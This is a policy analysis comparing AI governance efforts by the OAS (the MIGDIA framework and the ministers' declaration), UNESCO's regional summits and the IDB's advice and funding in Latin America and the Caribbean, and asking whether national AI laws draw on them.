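The OAS has supported the convention rather than competing with it. Its justice ministers recommended in 2004 that members consider joining, and Canada's project with the OAS worked alongside efforts to implement the convention. An adviser who helps a ministry prepare to join might therefore influence a statute that mentions only the convention. Even a binding commitment does not guarantee quick legislation, since Chile took five years after joining to pass its new law.

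## AI guidance from the OAS, UNESCO and the IDB, and what national AI laws draw on

The OAS has tried to produce its own text on AI, whereas on cybercrime it mostly supported another organisation's treaty. The OAS's *Open regional public consultation* (2024) explains that governments in the Americas had to choose among foreign models whose standards they did not know, and wanted a framework adapted to the region.

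### How officials drafted MIGDIA

MIGDIA has three parts. The guidelines cover 12 themes, including cybersecurity, open data and research. The regional study describes how countries govern data and AI, and makes recommendations. The model policy can be adapted by national or local governments. Since it is a policy and not a model law, a ministry could probably adopt much of it without congressional approval.

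Much of the framework concerns data governance, meaning the rules on who in government collects, keeps, shares and answers for data. There was good reason to begin there, because 70% of countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have no public body in charge of data and 83% have no inventory of the data they hold. Levy Yeyati (2025) cites these figures, which the IDB compiled with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, in *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, a paper for the IDB. He argues that without such inventories governments could not monitor European-style AI rules, which set duties according to a system's risk.

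The OAS's Department for Effective Public Management ran the drafting. The main working group consisted of officials appointed by governments through the GEALC Network, which links the region's digital-government agencies. Civil society groups and companies each had an advisory group. The participants agreed on the themes, then worked on them month by month for a year. They started from concept notes, discussed them and reviewed one another's drafts. The General Assembly formally gave the department this task in 2024, when the work was already under way. The public consultation opened on 8 November 2024, and the OAS presented the draft to digital-government ministers later that month.

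This method could influence national policy before any final text exists. An official who spends a year discussing data-sharing rules with colleagues from other countries may apply their ideas when drafting a decree at home, and nothing in the decree would show it. But officials could also bring their own countries' existing rules to the OAS. In that case, a later match between MIGDIA and a national policy would be especially weak evidence that the OAS influenced the policy.

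The governments were due to approve the guidelines at the Summit of the Americas in December 2025, but the host, the Dominican Republic, postponed the meeting. CSIS's *U.S.-Caribbean Relations*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, quotes the host government's explanation that "deep differences" made productive dialogue difficult. In May 2026, Wikipedia's *10th Summit of the Americas* still listed the meeting as upcoming, so the region's leaders had probably not endorsed the guidelines by then.

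There is also no known case of a country adopting the model policy. The OECD's *Inter-American Framework and Guidelines on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence (MIGDIA)* (2026), an entry in an online register of AI policies, mentions regional forums and roundtables in individual countries but no government that has adopted it, though such a short entry could easily miss an adoption. The AI task force that the OAS set up in June 2026 is not evidence of national adoption, because it concerns the organisation's own use of AI.

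### The ministers' declaration and the US grant

Meanwhile, another part of the OAS, the Executive Secretariat for Integral Development, which handles economic and social programmes, brought science and technology ministers to Washington on 12 and 13 December 2024. They adopted the OAS declaration *Towards the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Deployment of AI* (2024).

The ministers committed themselves to defining and carrying out an "Inter-American AI agenda". Most of their other decisions were weaker. They recommended that states help develop model governance frameworks, which each country could adapt, and encouraged them to share information and good practices. They also set up two working groups, one on models of governance and regulation and the other on regional cooperation. They encouraged states to contribute funding "according to available resources", without committing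 them to a particular sum.

The ministers wrote in the declaration that there was "no coordinated hemispheric effort" to use AI responsibly for development. They acknowledged some existing initiatives, including the digital-government network and a series of regional summits on AI ethics, but oddly did not mention MIGDIA, whose draft had gone out for comment a month earlier. Two parts of the OAS were therefore preparing model texts for the same governments. The ministers recommended that the development secretariat share knowledge with other OAS bodies, which might have reduced the overlap.

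On the first day of the meeting, the United States and the OAS launched a project called "Developing an Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework for the Americas". The U.S. Mission to the OAS (2024) put the US grant at over $1.1 million. In a press release, the head of the OAS's development secretariat, Kim Osborne, described a model regulatory framework as a centrepiece of the project (OAS, 2024). The project was the OAS's most direct attempt to shape national AI law. MIGDIA is mainly for public administration, whereas a regulatory framework could also set rules for companies.

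It is unclear whether the grant continued through 2025. President Trump paused foreign assistance less than six weeks after the launch, and this project may have been among the 31 that US agencies later terminated. If so, the loss would have been serious, because the ministers had set aside no money of their own to replace the grant.

### Objections from a participant

The most detailed criticism of MIGDIA comes from Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organization that sat on the civil society advisory group. In *Comentarios de Derechos Digitales* (18 December 2024), Lucía Camacho welcomed the decision to involve civil society and agreed that the region urgently needs serious data governance policies.

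She first complained that the department's selection criteria had kept out other organisations with decades of experience in digital rights, even though Derechos Digitales had asked the OAS to include them. She also complained that the published draft did not reflect the civil society group's latest contributions, or the more than 125 responses that companies, academics and other organisations had sent to the consultation, and that the OAS had not explained why.

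The timing weakens the second complaint. Camacho was writing less than six weeks after the consultation opened, and the OAS had marked the draft as subject to change, so officials may not have finished considering the comments. It remains unclear whether the final text took them up, which would be a fairer test. The OAS does not appear to have replied publicly to the critique.

Camacho also wanted the text to provide for public registers of cybersecurity incidents, notices to the people affected, a way for outside researchers to report security flaws, and legal protection for research that mines public and private data in the public interest. Derechos Digitales had argued throughout the drafting that the text should concentrate on data and say less about AI, since AI raises many questions that have little to do with data governance.

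Camacho's strongest objection is that the guidelines have too few links to the standards of the Inter-American Commission and Court of Human Rights. For example, a ministry that connects its databases on OAS advice needs to know about the right to see and correct one's data, which the Court recognised in the CAJAR case, because the more widely agencies share a record, the harder it is for the person concerned to trace and correct it. The OAS is also better placed than UNESCO or a development bank to explain regional case law.

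Finally, Camacho objected that only governments and the private sector had taken part in the December ministers' meeting. She seems to have overstated this, since the OAS press release, issued five days before her critique, lists academics and AI experts among more than 150 participants. But the release mentions no civil society groups, whose absence was her main concern. The ministers themselves recommended that the development secretariat include civil society organisations in later discussions. Those discussions would matter more if MIGDIA led to talks about a model AI law, as Camacho expected.

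### UNESCO's regular summits

The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2021) two years before work on MIGDIA began. The recommendation combines general values and principles with advice in areas such as ethical impact assessment, data policy and the environment. It is also soft law, and the OECD describes its implementation as voluntary, so UNESCO has no legal advantage over the OAS.

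In a UNESCO readiness assessment, a country uses UNESCO's method to examine its preparation for AI and identify gaps. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a position paper from civil society and academic groups, lists 14 places in the region that have completed one. Twelve of them, all but Cuba and Curaçao, are participating members of the OAS. A government that publishes its assessment acknowledges using UNESCO's method, but the assessment may never lead to a law.

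UNESCO has also backed a series of ministerial meetings. Ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago in October 2023 and in Montevideo a year later. They set up a working group and drew up a first roadmap for 2024 and 2025. They met again in Santo Domingo in June 2026, with support from UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, a SciDev.Net article, reports that 20 countries agreed to a new plan.

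OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) lists commitments for the following 12 months, including a regional group of specialists on AI and disinformation, a guide to rapid responses, an online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. A permanent working group will monitor progress, and ministers will meet every year. This is firmer follow-up than the OAS has arranged for MIGDIA, but it mainly tracks what the process itself produces, and none of the listed products is a national law.

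The OAS had some part in this process. Officials from 17 countries and territories met in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024, between the first two summits. According to OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance, the construction of AI ecosystems* (2026), their declaration acknowledges support from UNESCO in particular, and also from the OAS, the IDB, CAF, the European Union and a United Nations economic commission. This is the clearest acknowledgement of the OAS in a regional AI text, but the declaration does not adopt any OAS rule.

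The United States and Canada did not sign in Cartagena, but the OAS can bring both into a discussion of AI rules. This matters because US companies supply many of the systems the region uses. However, an OAS text has to allow for US objections, and the United States has already objected to large parts of the privacy principles.

### The IDB's advice and money

The IDB can combine policy advice with finance. In his paper, Levy Yeyati argues that good regulation helps companies adopt AI by making their obligations predictable. He divides the design of an AI law into three choices: whether to regulate the technology or its effects, whether to make rules binding or voluntary, and whether to treat everyone alike or vary duties by company, use or risk. He does not recommend one combination for every country. Governments with weak agencies might start with registers of AI systems, clauses in public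 contracts and basic incident reports, and leave certification and audits until later.

He takes his international models from UNESCO, the OECD, the European Union and several national governments, but not from the OAS or MIGDIA. This is slightly surprising, since the IDB and the OAS work together on the cybersecurity maturity reports. He also counts among the bank's own platforms a "GELAC Network", which appears to be the same network of officials through which governments drafted MIGDIA. The paper gives his views, not the bank's official position, so the omission does not prove that the IDB rejects the framework.

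The IDB has since published a closer competitor to MIGDIA's model policy. *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* (Martorell and Porrúa, 2026) advises governments to write a short set of operating rules in two or three months, without waiting for a full law. The rules would require ministries to document their AI systems, assess the effects of those that touch people's rights, and explain decisions in more detail where the risk is higher. The paper recommends that the rules follow OECD, UNESCO and G7 standards. Porrúa coordinates the bank's work on data and digital government, so officials who deal with the bank are likely to hear this advice directly.

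IDB funding is small so far. The bank's *Supporting the Advancement of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) describes a $650,000 regional project, which the bank approved in July 2025 and is now carrying out. That is less than the US promised the OAS, but the money comes from the bank's ordinary capital and does not depend on one donor's yearly decision. The bank can also lend governments money for the staff and systems its advisers recommend.

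| | OAS | UNESCO | IDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | MIGDIA open to all members; no known adopter of the model policy | 20 in the 2026 roadmap; 14 readiness assessments, including Curaçao's | Regional project for Latin America and the Caribbean |
| Money | US grant of over $1.1 million, present status unclear | Support from UNESCO and CAF, amount unclear | $650,000 project under way; can also lend |
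| Follow-up | Two working groups; roundtables in individual countries | Permanent working group and yearly summits | Monitors its own project |
| Acknowledged use | Thanked for support in the Cartagena Declaration | Readiness reports; special thanks in the Cartagena Declaration | Thanked for support in the Cartagena Declaration |

UNESCO is ahead on participation and follow-up. The funding comparison is less certain because the table has figures for only one OAS grant and one IDB project, and none for UNESCO.

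### What national laws and strategies cite

Several national AI laws and bills were drafted too early to draw on the published MIGDIA guidelines. Peru passed its AI law in 2023, and Brazil's main AI bill dates from the same year. Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024, six months before the OAS released its draft of the guidelines. Legislators could still draw on MIGDIA when amending the Brazilian and Chilean bills, which Martorell and Porrúa describe as pending, with Brazil's already approved by the Senate.

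Later texts, such as El Salvador's 2025 AI law, Peru's 2025 regulation and Peru's national strategy for 2026 to 2030, are better tests of OAS influence. Any acknowledgement of the OAS would most likely appear in their preambles and supporting memoranda. OECD's *Declaración de Santiago para promover una inteligencia artificial ética en América Latina* mentions the Peruvian strategy alongside the regional declaration.

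Surveys of the region indirectly indicate which texts are influential. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarises an industry alliance's white paper on AI governance in ten countries, including Peru, El Salvador, Brazil and Chile. The summary lists the OECD's AI principles, a 2024 United Nations resolution and the Santiago Declaration, "among others", as international texts, so the OAS may appear in the full paper. The texts that an industry group considers important are not necessarily those that legislators used. According to the Latin American AI index, ILIA, most countries took the GDPR as their main reference for data protection.

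If a document does not cite the OAS, that is only limited evidence that the OAS had no influence on it, because the OAS may have influenced the drafters through officials or advisers. The evidence is stronger when the drafters cite many other international texts. A citation of UNESCO's Recommendation is also limited evidence of influence, since a ministry may cite it because it is well known but take the actual rules from the European Union.

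Globethics, an ethics organisation, consulted 30 civil society and academic bodies for a position paper ahead of a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026. The paper relies on the UNESCO Recommendation, the OECD principles, a Council of Europe treaty on AI, and the Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo declarations. It does not cite MIGDIA or name the OAS. It uses UNESCO texts partly because the groups met in connection with the UNESCO-backed Santo Domingo summit, the day before it opened.

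But the paper does cite the inter-American human rights system, calling the American Convention, the Court's case law and the Commission's standards a "direct source of obligations" for states. Camacho had found this same body of law largely missing from the MIGDIA guidelines.
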